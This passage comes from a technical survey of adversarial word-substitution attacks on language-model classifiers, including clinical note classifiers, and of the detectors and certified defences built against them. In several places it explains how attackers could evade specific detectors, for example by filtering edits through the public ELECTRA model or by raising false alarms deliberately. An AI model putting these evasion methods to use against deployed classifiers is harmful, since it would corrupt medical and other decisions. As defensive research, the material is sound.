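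Misspellings are easier to find than synonym substitutions. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that assess scientific papers, people who knew about the attack and examined the text carefully located DeepWordBug's misspellings with 96% accuracy but did worse with TextFooler's synonyms. Shill (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested attacks on programs that recognise machine-written text and found that simple cleaning could undo many character edits but not synonym substitutions.

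### Counting misspellings

The simplest detector counts the words that a spelling checker doesn't recognise and flags texts with too many. In *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2020) tried this on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. The classifier was a version of ClinicalBERT that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It was only moderately good, with an AUROC of 0.768 on unedited summaries.

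They attacked it with DeepWordBug and with a white-box method called Text-FGM. For each important word, Text-FGM moves the embedding e a short distance ε in the direction that raises the loss L fastest:

e' = e + ε × ∇L/‖∇L‖.

It then replaces the word with the vocabulary word whose embedding is nearest to e', and moves on to the next most important word. When limited to changing 8% of the words, this attack succeeded on almost 80% of the summaries. In a 1,400-word summary, that limit allows 112 replacements, which is a lot of editing. The researchers say that people could not tell the edited summaries from the originals, but they report no test with readers, and the nearest word in embedding space may not be a synonym.

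Counting misspellings worked well against DeepWordBug, especially when the attack changed many words. Counting misspellings helped little against Text-FGM, which substituted real words, so the counts for edited and clean summaries overlapped almost completely. A few typos from an attack can also go unnoticed among those clinicians make themselves.

### Replacing rare words with frequent ones

Attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones. When PWWS edited full-length film reviews, the words it removed had appeared roughly 1,000 times in the training data on average, and the words it inserted about 80 times. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, built a detector, FGWS, on this difference. For each word below a frequency threshold, it collects synonyms from WordNet and neighbours in embedding space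 and substitutes the most frequent of them, provided that it is more frequent than the original word. If X is the incoming text, X* the rewritten one and y the label the classifier gave to X, the detector flags X when

F_y(X) - F_y(X*) > γ.

The detector raises an alarm when the rewriting makes the classifier much less confident in its original prediction. The linear classifier gives "agreeable, settled, mild pain" a score of -0.6, which corresponds to a 65% probability of being negative. If "pleasant" and "comfortable" are the frequent alternatives, the rewritten note scores +0.6 and the probability of "negative" falls to 35%. The drop of 0.29 would exceed a γ of 0.2. The detector would also flag the note if a nurse had really written "agreeable, settled".

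Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that their detector, FGWS, would flag at most 10% of clean validation texts. On full-length reviews, with RoBERTa as the classifier, it caught 81.5% of texts edited by the genetic attack and 76.4% of those edited by PWWS. On single sentences, the rates were 57.0% and 65.6%. An earlier detector, DISP, which uses BERT models trained on edited examples, did worse on the long reviews and about the same or slightly worse on the sentences. With the false-alarm limit lowered to 5% or 1%, FGWS still caught 33.6% to 90.0% of edited long reviews, depending on the attack and the limit.

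FGWS can raise false alarms when its word replacements change a text's meaning. In a DVD review containing the phrase "i wholeheartedly recommend this dvd", it replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree" and "munich" with "germany". RoBERTa's label changed from positive to negative, so FGWS flagged a genuine review. Clinical notes contain many more rare words than film reviews, including drug and disease names that have no common equivalent. Replacing them with similar but more common words could change the information about the patient.

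### Random synonyms and a vote

An attack usually needs several edits that work together, and random changes can break the combination. Wang, Xiong and He (2021) tested this in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* by hiding random words in news articles. With 40% of the words hidden, a convolutional network still correctly classified more than 90% of the unedited articles and about half of the articles that TextFooler had edited to fool it.

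Their detector, RS&V, replaces words with random synonyms instead of hiding them. It makes 25 copies of the incoming text and, for long film reviews, replaces 80% of the eligible words in each copy, leaving very common words alone. It adds up the classifier's scores for the copies and picks the label with the highest total. If this label differs from the classifier's label for the incoming text, the detector flags the text and returns the label chosen from the copies.

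Many of the copies are poor English. In one, "puts users at risk" became "blue users at risk". The vote can still work with some bad copies because their errors are random, whereas the attacker's edits all push towards the same wrong label.

On full-length film reviews, five attacks reduced BERT's accuracy to an average of 14.6%. RS&V raised that average to 88.7%, compared with 82.0% for FGWS and 66.6% for DISP, and accuracy on unedited text stayed at about 92%. RS&V has to run the classifier 25 extra times for every text. A hospital would also need synonym sets for medical language. Wang, Park and colleagues warn that these are hard to compile because so many words in clinical notes are names.

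### Unusual internal representations

Instead of rewriting the text, a detector can examine the vector that the classifier computes just before it chooses a label. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, recorded these vectors for the training texts of each class and fitted a Gaussian distribution to them. Leaving out a constant factor, the density at a vector z is

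p(z) ∝ exp(-½ (z - μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z - μ)),

where μ is the average vector of the class and Σ describes how its components vary together. The detector flags a text whose vector has a low density.

Suppose the vector were a single number, and positive notes had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The density at 4 would be 61% of the density at 5. At 1.5 it would be 0.2%, so the detector would flag a note there.

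Each BERT vector has 768 numbers, too many to estimate Σ reliably. Yoo and colleagues therefore reduced the vectors to 100 numbers with kernel PCA, a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then fitted the distribution to the most compact subset of the training texts, so that a few outliers would not distort it. They call this method robust density estimation, or RDE. It needs white-box access to the classifier but no edited examples.

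This method works partly because attacks stop as soon as the predicted label changes, which leaves the edited text just past the boundary between the classes, in a region with few training texts. Unedited borderline texts may lie there too. That would be a problem for clinical sentiment, since clinicians often disagree about a note's label. The false-alarm rate on such notes could be much higher than the rate measured on film reviews.

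### Language models as detectors

A language model can help find words that don't fit their context. One method measures perplexity, which is high when a model such as GPT-2 assigns low probabilities to the words in a text. Perplexity is a weak signal because people also write unpredictable sentences, and attacks with masked language models insert predictable words.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, used ELECTRA, a model whose training closely resembles the detection task. During that training, a small model replaces some of the words in a text with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA learns to say which words are replacements. RTD-Guard works in four steps:

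1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. It submits the original and masked texts to the classifier and compares the confidence in the original label.
4. It flags the text if the confidence changes by more than about 0.3.

After an attack on one sports story, the classifier labeled it "Sci/Tech" with 63% confidence. When the detector masked the suspicious words, the label returned to "Sports" with 98% confidence.

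The method needs only two queries and no access to the classifier's gradients. Zhu and colleagues found that it worked better than masking the words with the largest gradients. In a clean review, those words tend to express the sentiment, so masking them changes the prediction and causes a false alarm. The words that ELECTRA scores as least natural in clean text are mostly names and rare terms, which matter less to a film review's sentiment.

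The table compares detectors protecting BERT at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The figures for long reviews come from Zhu and colleagues and those for single sentences from Yoo and colleagues. Morris and colleagues designed "Strict TextFooler", a version of TextFooler with tighter limits.

| Detection rate | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Strict TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reviews, perplexity | 43.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
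| Long reviews, FGWS | 84.6% | 88.2% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| Long reviews, RDE | 96.6% | 88.2% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Long reviews, RTD-Guard | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Single sentences, perplexity | 31.7% | 29.2% | 22.2% | |
| Single sentences, FGWS | 60.8% | 79.9% | 34.7% | |
| Single sentences, RDE | 66.1% | 54.3% | 48.0% | |

Edits are much harder to detect in short texts, probably because the detector has less evidence. RTD-Guard's tests did not include the single-sentence reviews. Masking five tokens removes almost a third of a 16-word sentence but leaves most of a 150-word review intact. Clinical notes could cause a different problem, since the rare terms that ELECTRA scores as unnatural may be the drug names and diagnoses that the prediction should depend on.

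General-purpose models can also explain why a text seems altered and rewrite it. In *ExplainableGuard*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) prompted the reasoning model DeepSeek-Reasoner to check a text's characters, words, structure and meaning, decide whether someone had tampered with it, and produce a cleaned version. They tested the system with PromptAttack attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model. The rewriting reduced the attack success rate from 56.0% to 40.9% on single-sentence film reviews and from 38.7% to 30.1% on full-length ones, so most of the successful attacks on both kinds of review still worked.

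Guan and colleagues call these results preliminary and say the system is too slow for real-time use. They did not measure how often it changes unedited text. They report that judges would have trusted it on 72.5% of 40 examples, but all 40 were successful defences, and an example counted as trusted if either of two judges said "yes".

### Comparing a summary with the patient's measurements

Wang, Park and colleagues developed MATCH, which uses the non-text parts of a hospital record to detect edits to the discharge summary. They assume that an attacker can alter the summary but not the patient's measurements. They consider this realistic because outside companies often produce the summaries from dictation.

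MATCH uses two models, each trained to predict readmission. ClinicalBERT processes the summary, and a second network processes 90 measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results, from the last 120 hours before discharge. Each model turns its input into a vector. Two small networks, p₁ and p₂, then map these vectors into a shared space. Training on clean records adjusts the small networks so that the summary and the measurements of the same patient end up close together. If F₁(m₁) is the vector for the summary and F₂(m₂) the vector for the measurements, the detector flags the summary when

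‖p₁(F₁(m₁)) - p₂(F₂(m₂))‖ > δ.

An edit that makes a high-risk patient's summary look low-risk should change the first vector but not the second. The threshold δ determines how many clean summaries pass.

When Text-FGM could change up to 16% of the words, MATCH caught just over 60% of the edited summaries and flagged about 20% of the clean ones. It caught a similar share of the summaries edited by DeepWordBug, but flagged about 30% of the clean ones. Filtering first by the misspelling count made detection of DeepWordBug's edits nearly perfect.

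MATCH was worse at separating edited summaries from clean ones when Text-FGM could change at most 8% of the words than when it could change 16%. Because the attack also succeeded almost 80% of the time at the 8% limit, an attacker has little reason to make the heavier edits that produced the 60% figure.

The measurements are also an incomplete check on the text. A summary may say that a patient lives alone or has refused follow-up care, either of which could affect readmission without changing the patient's blood pressure. Sentiment is probably even less closely related to the measurements. A nurse can find a dying patient pleasant, so a warm note beside alarming measurements is not evidence of tampering.

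### How many alarms are real

A detector's alarms are less useful when edited notes are rare. Suppose someone has altered 100 of a hospital's 100,000 notes, and a detector has the rates MATCH achieved at 16%, catching 60% of altered notes and flagging 20% of clean ones. It would catch 60 altered notes and miss 40, and it would also flag 19,980 of the 99,900 clean notes. Only 60 of its 20,040 alarms, or about 0.3%, would be real. Staff would have to check an average of 334 flagged notes to find each altered one.

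In general, if π is the share of notes that someone has edited, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

tπ / (tπ + f(1 - π)).

When edits are rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. The table applies the formula to the same 100,000 notes. The second row uses RTD-Guard's rates for TextFooler on film reviews, and the last two rows are hypothetical.

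| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Edited notes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 60 | 19,980 | 0.3% |
| 98.5% | 10% | 98 or 99 | 9,990 | 1.0% |
| 60% | 1% | 60 | 999 | 5.7% |
| 60% | 0.06% | 60 | 60 | 50% |

If one clinical note in a thousand has been edited, a detector that catches nearly all edited notes but also flags a tenth of clean ones will produce about one real alarm in a hundred. This problem is hard to see in published scores because the experiments usually test on similar numbers of edited and clean texts. The same detector can have an F1 score above 90% on such a balanced test and close to zero in a hospital where edits are rare.

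The assumption that one note in a thousand is edited is only an illustration. If a hospital already suspected one source of notes, and a tenth of those notes were edited, the same 60% detection rate and 20% false alarm rate would make a quarter of the alarms real.

### Attacks that target the detector too

Most of these results come from static tests, in which the attacker edits the text to fool the classifier and knows nothing about the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker keeps only edits that change the predicted label without triggering the detector. For instance, an attacker can try to evade FGWS by choosing common replacement words.

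Wang, Xiong and He ran this kind of test on a convolutional network that sorts news articles. When the attacks targeted the network and FGWS together, accuracy was between 43% and 51%, compared with an average of 77% when they targeted the network alone. With RS&V, accuracy remained between 81% and 89%. The researchers suggest that RS&V's random choices make the attacker's search unreliable, because an edit that seems to help in one query may not help in the next. However, an attacker could repeat each query and average the answers to remove some of the randomness. The test covered only one dataset and one small classifier, so it is limited evidence that RS&V would withstand a determined attacker.

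Yoo and colleagues tested an attacker who knew that RDE detects texts near the boundary and so kept editing after the label had changed, to push the text further into the wrong class. This required more queries and changed more words. For TextFooler on full-length reviews with BERT, it lowered RDE's AUROC from 97.7% to 94.7%. The AUROC recovered to 95.6% after the researchers adjusted the classifier using 80 edited texts that the detector had caught earlier.

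FGWS did slightly better against these stronger attacks than against the static ones, which seems to contradict the result on news articles. This attacker, however, was trying to evade RDE, and doing so took more substitutions, which gave FGWS more rare words to find. A detector's performance against an attack designed for another detector is weak evidence of how it would handle one designed for itself.

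An attacker with full access to the model can search directly for edits that raise the density. Yoo and colleagues found that such edits evaded RDE, but only by making the text less grammatical and less similar to the original. They argue that human readers or other detectors would then notice the edits. That may be true, but many notes go through a classifier before anyone reads them.

The other detectors have had easier tests. Zhu and colleagues evaluated RTD-Guard on edited texts from Yoo and colleagues' collection, which predates RTD-Guard, so the edits were not designed to evade it. ELECTRA is publicly available, so an attacker could run it on every candidate word and reject any it marks as replacements. Wang, Park and colleagues attacked ClinicalBERT alone and did not try to keep the summary consistent with the measurements. Guan and colleagues also attacked only the classifier, and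 they acknowledge that an attacker could exploit blind spots in the rewriting model.

An attacker may even want to set off the detector. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes edits that make a detector flag a text while the classifier still labels it correctly. The paper tested these edits against three detectors protecting four classifiers. Staff who check the flagged texts and find the labels correct may stop trusting the detector, and this would happen quickly in a hospital where only 0.3% of alarms were real to begin with.

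### Detecting an edit and recovering the label

After a detector flags a text, someone still has to decide its label. Yoo and colleagues point out that a company surveying public opinion can discard suspicious reviews, because it wants to know what customers think, not what the attacker wrote. RDE suits this use because it gives a suspicion score but no corrected label. A hospital can't discard a patient's discharge summary, so it needs either a correct label or a person to supply one.

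With only two labels, one option is to reverse the prediction for every flagged text. Wang, Park and colleagues did this to compare MATCH with other defences. When the attack could change 16% of the words, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 52.5%. This was better than the 43.5% they got by training the classifier on edited examples, but far below the 67.2% on clean summaries. (These figures probably include some clean summaries. An attack that succeeds almost 80% of the time should leave an accuracy nearer 13%.)

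Reversing labels also makes predictions for clean summaries less accurate. ClinicalBERT would classify 672 of 1,000 clean summaries correctly. If MATCH flagged 200 of the 1,000 at random, reversing their labels would make about 134 correct predictions wrong and 66 wrong ones correct, so accuracy would fall to about 60%.

FGWS and RS&V produce a new label from the rewritten text. For full-length reviews edited by PWWS, FGWS raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4%. FGWS can correct a label without restoring the original words. In a news story edited by TextFooler, FGWS, RS&V and DISP all led to the correct label, although none of them recovered the original text.

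A corrected label can be enough when a program only counts positive and negative reviews, but not when a clinician will read the note, because the altered words are still there. If an attacker has changed "mild pain" to "severe pain", both versions are plausible, and a reader can't tell from the text alone which one the nurse wrote.

Guan and colleagues' system also tries to restore the original words, which risks changing words the writer meant. One long film review was mostly favourable, complained about the ending, and finished with "except for that, I hate the movie". DeepSeek-Reasoner judged that "hate" contradicted the rest and changed it to "love". This was a reasonable guess, and the experiment counted it as a successful defence. But people sometimes end a review or a clinical note with a sentence that contradicts the rest, and in a note that sentence may report that the patient has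 just got worse.

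## Training and proof methods that make classifiers resist edits

A detector leaves the classifier itself just as vulnerable to edits. Other defences train the classifier on edited inputs or make it treat synonyms as the same word, so that edits no longer flip its label. Some also come with a proof that no edit in a stated set can change the prediction.

### Training against the worst edit

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ, such as the weights in the linear classifier, to make the average loss on the training texts small. Adversarial training tries to make the average worst-case loss small. Let B(X) be the set of allowed versions of a text X, including X itself, and let Y be its correct label. The aim is to find

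min over θ of E[ max over X' in B(X) of L(θ, X', Y) ],

where L is the loss and E is the average over the training texts. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum trains the model to withstand it.

For a positive note with score s, the linear classifier's loss is log(1 + e^(-s)). The note "pleasant, comfortable, mild pain" has a score of +0.6 and a loss of 0.44. If the only allowed edit replaces "comfortable" with "settled", the worst version has a score of -0.2 and a loss of 0.80. A training step on that version raises the weight of "settled" but not that of "comfortable", which shrinks the gap between the two weights that made the attack possible.

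Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for real texts, because there are too many possible versions to check. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word in a film review to change to one of a few similar words, which gave the median review 10^31 possible versions.

One approximation is to run an attack such as PWWS on some training texts, add the results with their original labels, and train again. Because the attack is slow, the added texts cover few of the possible edits. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019), Wang, Jin and colleagues added attacked texts equal to 10% of the training set. This raised a convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS on full-length film reviews from 4.4% to only 5.3%, and BERT's from 40.7% to 52.2%. The method also assumes that the edits preserve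 the correct label. When they don't, as in the "sappy motorbike" review, training on the original positive label would teach the classifier a mistake.

The other approximation skips words and moves the embeddings. If X now stands for the embeddings of a text, the inner problem becomes

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, X + δ, Y).

The program starts with a small shift δ and repeatedly changes it by a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Whenever the shift becomes longer than ε, the program shortens it to ε. The shifted embedding usually matches no real word, so an attacker couldn't use it, but this does not matter in training. This approach needs no synonym list or separate attack program. But a word's synonyms don't form a neat ball around its embedding, so the training may cover some harmless directions and miss a distant synonym.

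### Comparing defences under equal limits

Papers on defences often use different attacks and limits, so their results are hard to compare. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested ten published defences and one of their own under the same limits. Attackers could try up to 50 replacements per word, had to keep the sentence-encoder similarity at 0.84 or above, and could make at most 50 queries per word of text. They could change up to 10% of the words in a full-length film review or 30% in a news item. The defenders could not see the attackers' synonym sets.

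The table shows some of the results for BERT on the film reviews.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | After TextFooler | After TextBugger | After BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Attacked texts added | 91.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| Embeddings moved (FreeLB) | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Embeddings moved further (FreeLB++) | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |
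| Random synonyms (SAFER) | 91.5% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| Random hidden words (RanMASK) | 92.3% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |

FreeLB++, the team's variant of FreeLB, removes the limit ε and takes more steps, so the embeddings move further. Li and colleagues found that clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps and accuracy under attack at 30. They suggest that accuracy fell beyond these points because the shifted embeddings had become too unlike the originals. Each step also requires another forward and backward pass through the model, so this protection greatly increases the computation needed for training.

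On the film reviews, moving the embeddings worked better than adding attacked texts against all three attacks, and it slightly improved clean accuracy. On news items, adding attacked texts did better against TextFooler (38.6%) than ordinary FreeLB (31.6%), but worse than FreeLB++ (51.5%). Against BERT-Attack on news items, however, FreeLB++ reached only 41.8%, below FreeLB (43.9%) and RanMASK (49.5%).

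Even the best defence lost about half its accuracy on film reviews. Some predictions counted as errors may have been correct, since Morris and colleagues found that preserving meaning required a similarity limit far stricter than 0.84. But every defence was tested under the same limits, so the ranking is more informative than the absolute figures.

The way a defence combines its predictions can also make it look stronger. SAFER and RanMASK classify many altered copies of a text. In the main comparison, they averaged the classifier's scores over the copies. When SAFER counted the copies' labels as votes instead, its accuracy on news items under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to TextFooler's use of score changes to guide its edits. The votes are often nearly unanimous, so replacing one word doesn't change the reported score. The benchmark did not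 include hard-label attacks, which don't need such scores.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) is a newer benchmark of defences against text attacks. The 2021 rankings come from tests on BERT alone, so they may not hold for later models.

### Retraining on single-word edits

Xu and colleagues measured how easily one word can flip a label, and also tried to make classifiers resist such edits. In each training step, they edited half of the texts, using the gradient to choose the single-word substitution likely to do the most damage. For the rest, they chose at random whether to leave the text unchanged, make a random substitution, or insert a word that is much more common in texts with a different label.

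Averaged over four datasets, ρ (the share of sentence-word pairs in which the word cannot flip the sentence's prediction) rose by 14.6 percentage points for BERT and 13.9 for DistilBERT. The success rate of the single-word attack fell by 30.4 points for BERT and 21.2 for DistilBERT. For BERT, ρ rose from 81.3% to about 95.9%, and the attack's success rate fell from 87.6% to 57.2%, a relative fall of about 35%.

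Xu and colleagues measured that improvement in ρ on sentences from the training set. On test sentences, ρ rose by only 8.7 points for BERT and 8.4 for DistilBERT, so part of the larger gain came from measuring the classifiers on sentences they had been trained on.

The averages also include a failure with DistilBERT on film reviews. The attack's success rate fell from 93.5% to 61.8% against BERT, but went from 73.2% to 73.4% against DistilBERT. DistilBERT's ρ on test sentences still improved by 6.9 points, because fewer words could flip a label, but the attack found one that worked for most reviews.

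The retraining also lowered the success rates of three other attacks, TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, in 20 of 24 comparisons, even though these attacks can change several words. Accuracy on unedited texts usually changed by about a point or less, and the retrained classifier takes no longer to label a text.

However, a classifier can also raise ρ by ignoring real changes of sentiment, and this training may encourage that. The training adds words that are much more common in negative reviews, probably including "dull" and "awful", to positive reviews. It keeps the label "positive" without checking whether the edit has changed the sentiment.

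### Giving all synonyms the same code

Synonym encoding replaces every word with a representative of its synonym set before classification. If "comfortable" and "settled" share a representative, the classifier receives the same input for both, so swapping them cannot affect its output. The method resembles spelling correction, except that it maps correctly spelled words to one another.

Wang and colleagues build the sets from the same adjusted embeddings that TextFooler uses. Their program goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least frequent. For each word without a code, it checks up to ten neighbours within a fixed distance. The word takes the code of the nearest neighbour that already has one, or becomes its own code if none does. The program then gives the same code to any neighbours that still lack one. The researchers train the classifier as usual on the encoded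 texts.

On full-length film reviews, synonym encoding lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 92.3% to 89.5% but raised its accuracy under the PWWS attack from 40.7% to 89.3%. The convolutional network's clean accuracy fell from 88.7% to 86.8%, while its accuracy under PWWS rose from 4.4% to 71.1%. The attacks used synonyms from the same embeddings as the defence, so most replacements probably had the same code as the original word. An attacker who took replacements from a masked language model could find more words with a different code.

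The boundaries between sets are hard to draw because "good" may be close to "decent", "decent" to "mediocre", and "mediocre" to "bad". Jia and colleagues calculated that if every such chain became one set, 19,122 of 50,000 words would share a single code, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Wang and colleagues avoid this extreme by limiting the distance and the number of neighbours, but their method still depends on the order in which it visits the words. It can give the same code to both ends of a chain, and it can also separate two close synonyms, which an attacker can then swap to change the prediction.

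Giving similar words the same code erases differences in strength and tone, even when the sets of words are well chosen. This matters little for "pleasant" and "agreeable", but if "mild", "slight" and "moderate" share a code, a classifier can't detect that a patient's pain went from slight to moderate.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the loss of fine distinctions is not a serious problem, because replacing 10% of the words in news articles with arbitrary words lowered the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network by only 2.4%. But random replacements mostly affect unimportant words, and a news topic rarely depends on shades of meaning. The small drop in clean accuracy on film reviews is better evidence, though film reviews have only two labels, and a task with graded labels could lose more accuracy.

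### Proving that no listed edit works

Certified robustness means a proof that no edit in a stated set can change the prediction. A failed attack does not prove this, because a better search might succeed.

For the linear classifier the proof is simple. Suppose that the words of the note "pleasant, comfortable, mild pain" have these synonym sets, with weights in brackets:

| Word | Synonym set | Lowest weight |
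|---|---|---|
| pleasant | pleasant (+1.2), nice (+1.0), agreeable (+0.8), amiable (+0.7) | +0.7 |
| comfortable | comfortable (+0.9), settled (+0.1) | +0.1 |
| mild | mild (+0.1), slight (0.0) | 0.0 |
| pain | pain (-1.6), soreness (-1.8) | -1.8 |

The score is a sum, so the lowest possible score is the sum of the lowest weights:

0.7 + 0.1 + 0.0 - 1.8 = -1.0.

This is below zero, so the note is not certified. The worst version, "amiable, settled, slight soreness", would get the label "negative".

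If the note also said "cheerful", with a weight of +1.5 and a lowest synonym weight of +1.2, the worst score would be +0.2. The note would then be certified, because no combination of the listed synonyms could make it negative.

The four minimizations replace a check of all 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. The reduction in work grows quickly with the length of the note. For a note of 100 words with ten options each, the program looks up 1,000 weights instead of scoring 10^100 notes.

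### Carrying intervals through a network

In a neural network, words interact, so the most damaging replacement for one word can depend on the others. Jia and colleagues handle this with interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for every value the network computes.

For each word, the program finds the smallest and largest value of each number in the embedding across the synonym set. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, and the set contains "comfortable" at (0.9, 0.2) and "settled" at (0.1, 0.6). The first number ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and the second from 0.2 to 0.6.

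The program passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. Multiplying a range by a positive weight keeps its lower and upper ends in order, while a negative weight swaps them. If a function only increases, the program can apply it to each end separately. If the lower end of the final score is above zero, the program certifies the label "positive".

The ranges can be wider than necessary. If the next layer adds the two embedding numbers, "comfortable" gives 1.1 and "settled" gives 0.7, but the calculated range is 0.3 to 1.5 because it includes combinations, such as (0.1, 0.2), that belong to neither word. A text that fails the test may therefore still be safe, whereas in the linear example a failure always meant that a harmful edit existed.

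Jia and colleagues made the ranges narrower through training. They minimized

(1 - λ) × ordinary loss + λ × upper bound on the worst loss,

where λ sets the importance of the bound. They started with very small ranges and widened them gradually. They also let the network adjust its word vectors so that synonyms would fit into a smaller box. Without that adjustment, they could not certify more than 52.2% of reviews in their development set.

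The table shows results for a convolutional network on 1,000 full-length film reviews. Certified accuracy is the share of texts for which the program proves that the classifier gives the correct label to every allowed version.

| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With four random edited versions of each review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
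| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true share of safe reviews lies between the figures in the two columns. It is at most 75.0%, because the attack may have missed some harmful edits, and the proof shows that it is at least 74.2%. For the network trained on random edits, the share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

This protection lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. Across the models tested, a pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. Checking the certificates for the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, compared with more than three hours for the genetic attack.

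The problem is worse in deeper networks because the excess width accumulates with each layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use on BERT.

### Proving that a vote will hold

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this problem by treating the classifier as a black box. It replaces each word of a text with a random synonym, classifies many such copies, and outputs the label with the most votes. The detector RS&V also votes over random synonyms, but SAFER adds a proof of robustness to synonym substitutions.

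SAFER replaces each word with one drawn at random from a set of up to 100 related words. If "comfortable" and "settled" have nearly the same set, the random copies of a note look much the same whichever word the note contained, so an attacker who swaps the two words can't change the vote across those copies by much.

Let g(X, c) be the probability that a random copy of X gets the label c. For each word, let q be the smallest share of its replacement set that it has in common with the set of any of its synonyms. If the attacker may change every word, an edit can change g by at most

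Q = 1 - (the product of q over all words in the text).

The vote for the correct label can fall by Q while the vote for its closest rival rises by Q. SAFER therefore certifies the text when

g(X, correct label) - g(X, closest rival) > 2Q.

For a four-word note in which each q is 0.95, the product is 0.81, so Q is 0.19 and the lead has to exceed 0.37. A vote of 70% to 30% would be enough, but 65% to 35% would not. In a long text, many overlaps of 0.95 would multiply to nearly zero, so no lead would be large enough. However, words in a small synonym group all have the same replacement set, so their q is 1 and they don't weaken the guarantee.

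SAFER can't classify every possible copy, so it estimates the votes from a sample and applies a statistical test. Its guarantee therefore has a small, chosen probability of error.

With BERT as the classifier, SAFER certified 87.35% of full-length film reviews. TextFooler lowered the accuracy of an undefended BERT to 20.1%. With a convolutional network, SAFER certified 81.16% of the film reviews, slightly more than the 79.74% that Ye and colleagues measured for interval bounds. On Amazon reviews, SAFER certified only 24.92% and interval bounds 14.00%, so the high rates for film reviews don't hold for every kind of text.

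The size of the replacement sets matters because larger sets overlap more but contain less suitable words. These are the results for the convolutional network on film reviews:

| Maximum words in a replacement set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

With 1,000 words, an attacker could do little further damage, but the random replacements had already ruined many of the reviews.

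### What the proof depends on

A certificate covers only the edits on its list. In the 2021 benchmark, where the attackers used a different synonym list, SAFER's accuracy on film reviews under TextFooler was 39.5%, less than half of the certified figure. The different list is not the only cause of the gap, because the benchmark also averaged scores over only 16 copies. In a separate test on news items that isolated the list's effect, SAFER's accuracy was 46.6% with access to the attackers' synonyms and 31.8% without it. These proofs also do not cover typos, added words or rewritten sentences.

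A longer list of synonyms is not always better, because the classifier has to give the same label to every version of the text that the list allows. Jia and colleagues took up to eight neighbours per word from the adjusted embeddings in which Chiang and Lee found few real synonyms. If a clinical list treated "refuses" as a synonym of "denies", the certificate would prove that swapping them does not change the label, even though a doctor needs to know which one applies.

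Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because the papers may define synonyms differently. Interval bounds certified 74.2% of film reviews in the original paper and 79.74% in Ye and colleagues' tests, which used a different definition.

A certificate for a new hospital note also shows only that the listed edits would not change the classifier's answer, which may already be wrong. Certified accuracy uses test texts whose correct labels are known, but a new note has no known label.

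### Certificates for larger models

Recent work on large language models mostly uses randomized smoothing, the general name for voting over randomly altered copies of a text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that smoothing works with any model, while methods that calculate bounds inside the network are hard to scale. Several versions of smoothing remove words instead of replacing them, such as *AdaptDel* (2025), which deletes words at an adaptable rate, and RanMASK, which hides them.

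Hiding words makes a synonym list unnecessary. If a copy shows s of a text's n words, and an attacker has changed d of them, the chance that none of the changed words is visible is

C(n - d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Suppose that a review has 20 words and each copy shows two. One changed word is visible in 10% of the copies, two in 19.5% and three in 28.4%. If 75% of the copies get the label "positive", changing two words can lower that share to 55.5% at worst, but changing three could bring it below half. The review is certified for two changes.

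This guarantee holds for any replacement, including opposites, so the label would provably stay "positive" even if the two changes turned "brilliant" into "dull" and "love" into "hate". Certifying more changes is therefore not necessarily an improvement for a short text.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, applied a related method to GPT-3.5, which they could reach only through an online service. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The program then makes 1,000 copies with random synonyms, groups them by meaning, and counts votes only from the largest group. The method certified predictions against an average of 1.58 word changes for single-sentence film reviews and 3.51 for news items. With the same shortening step, RanMASK averaged 1.24 and 2.78.

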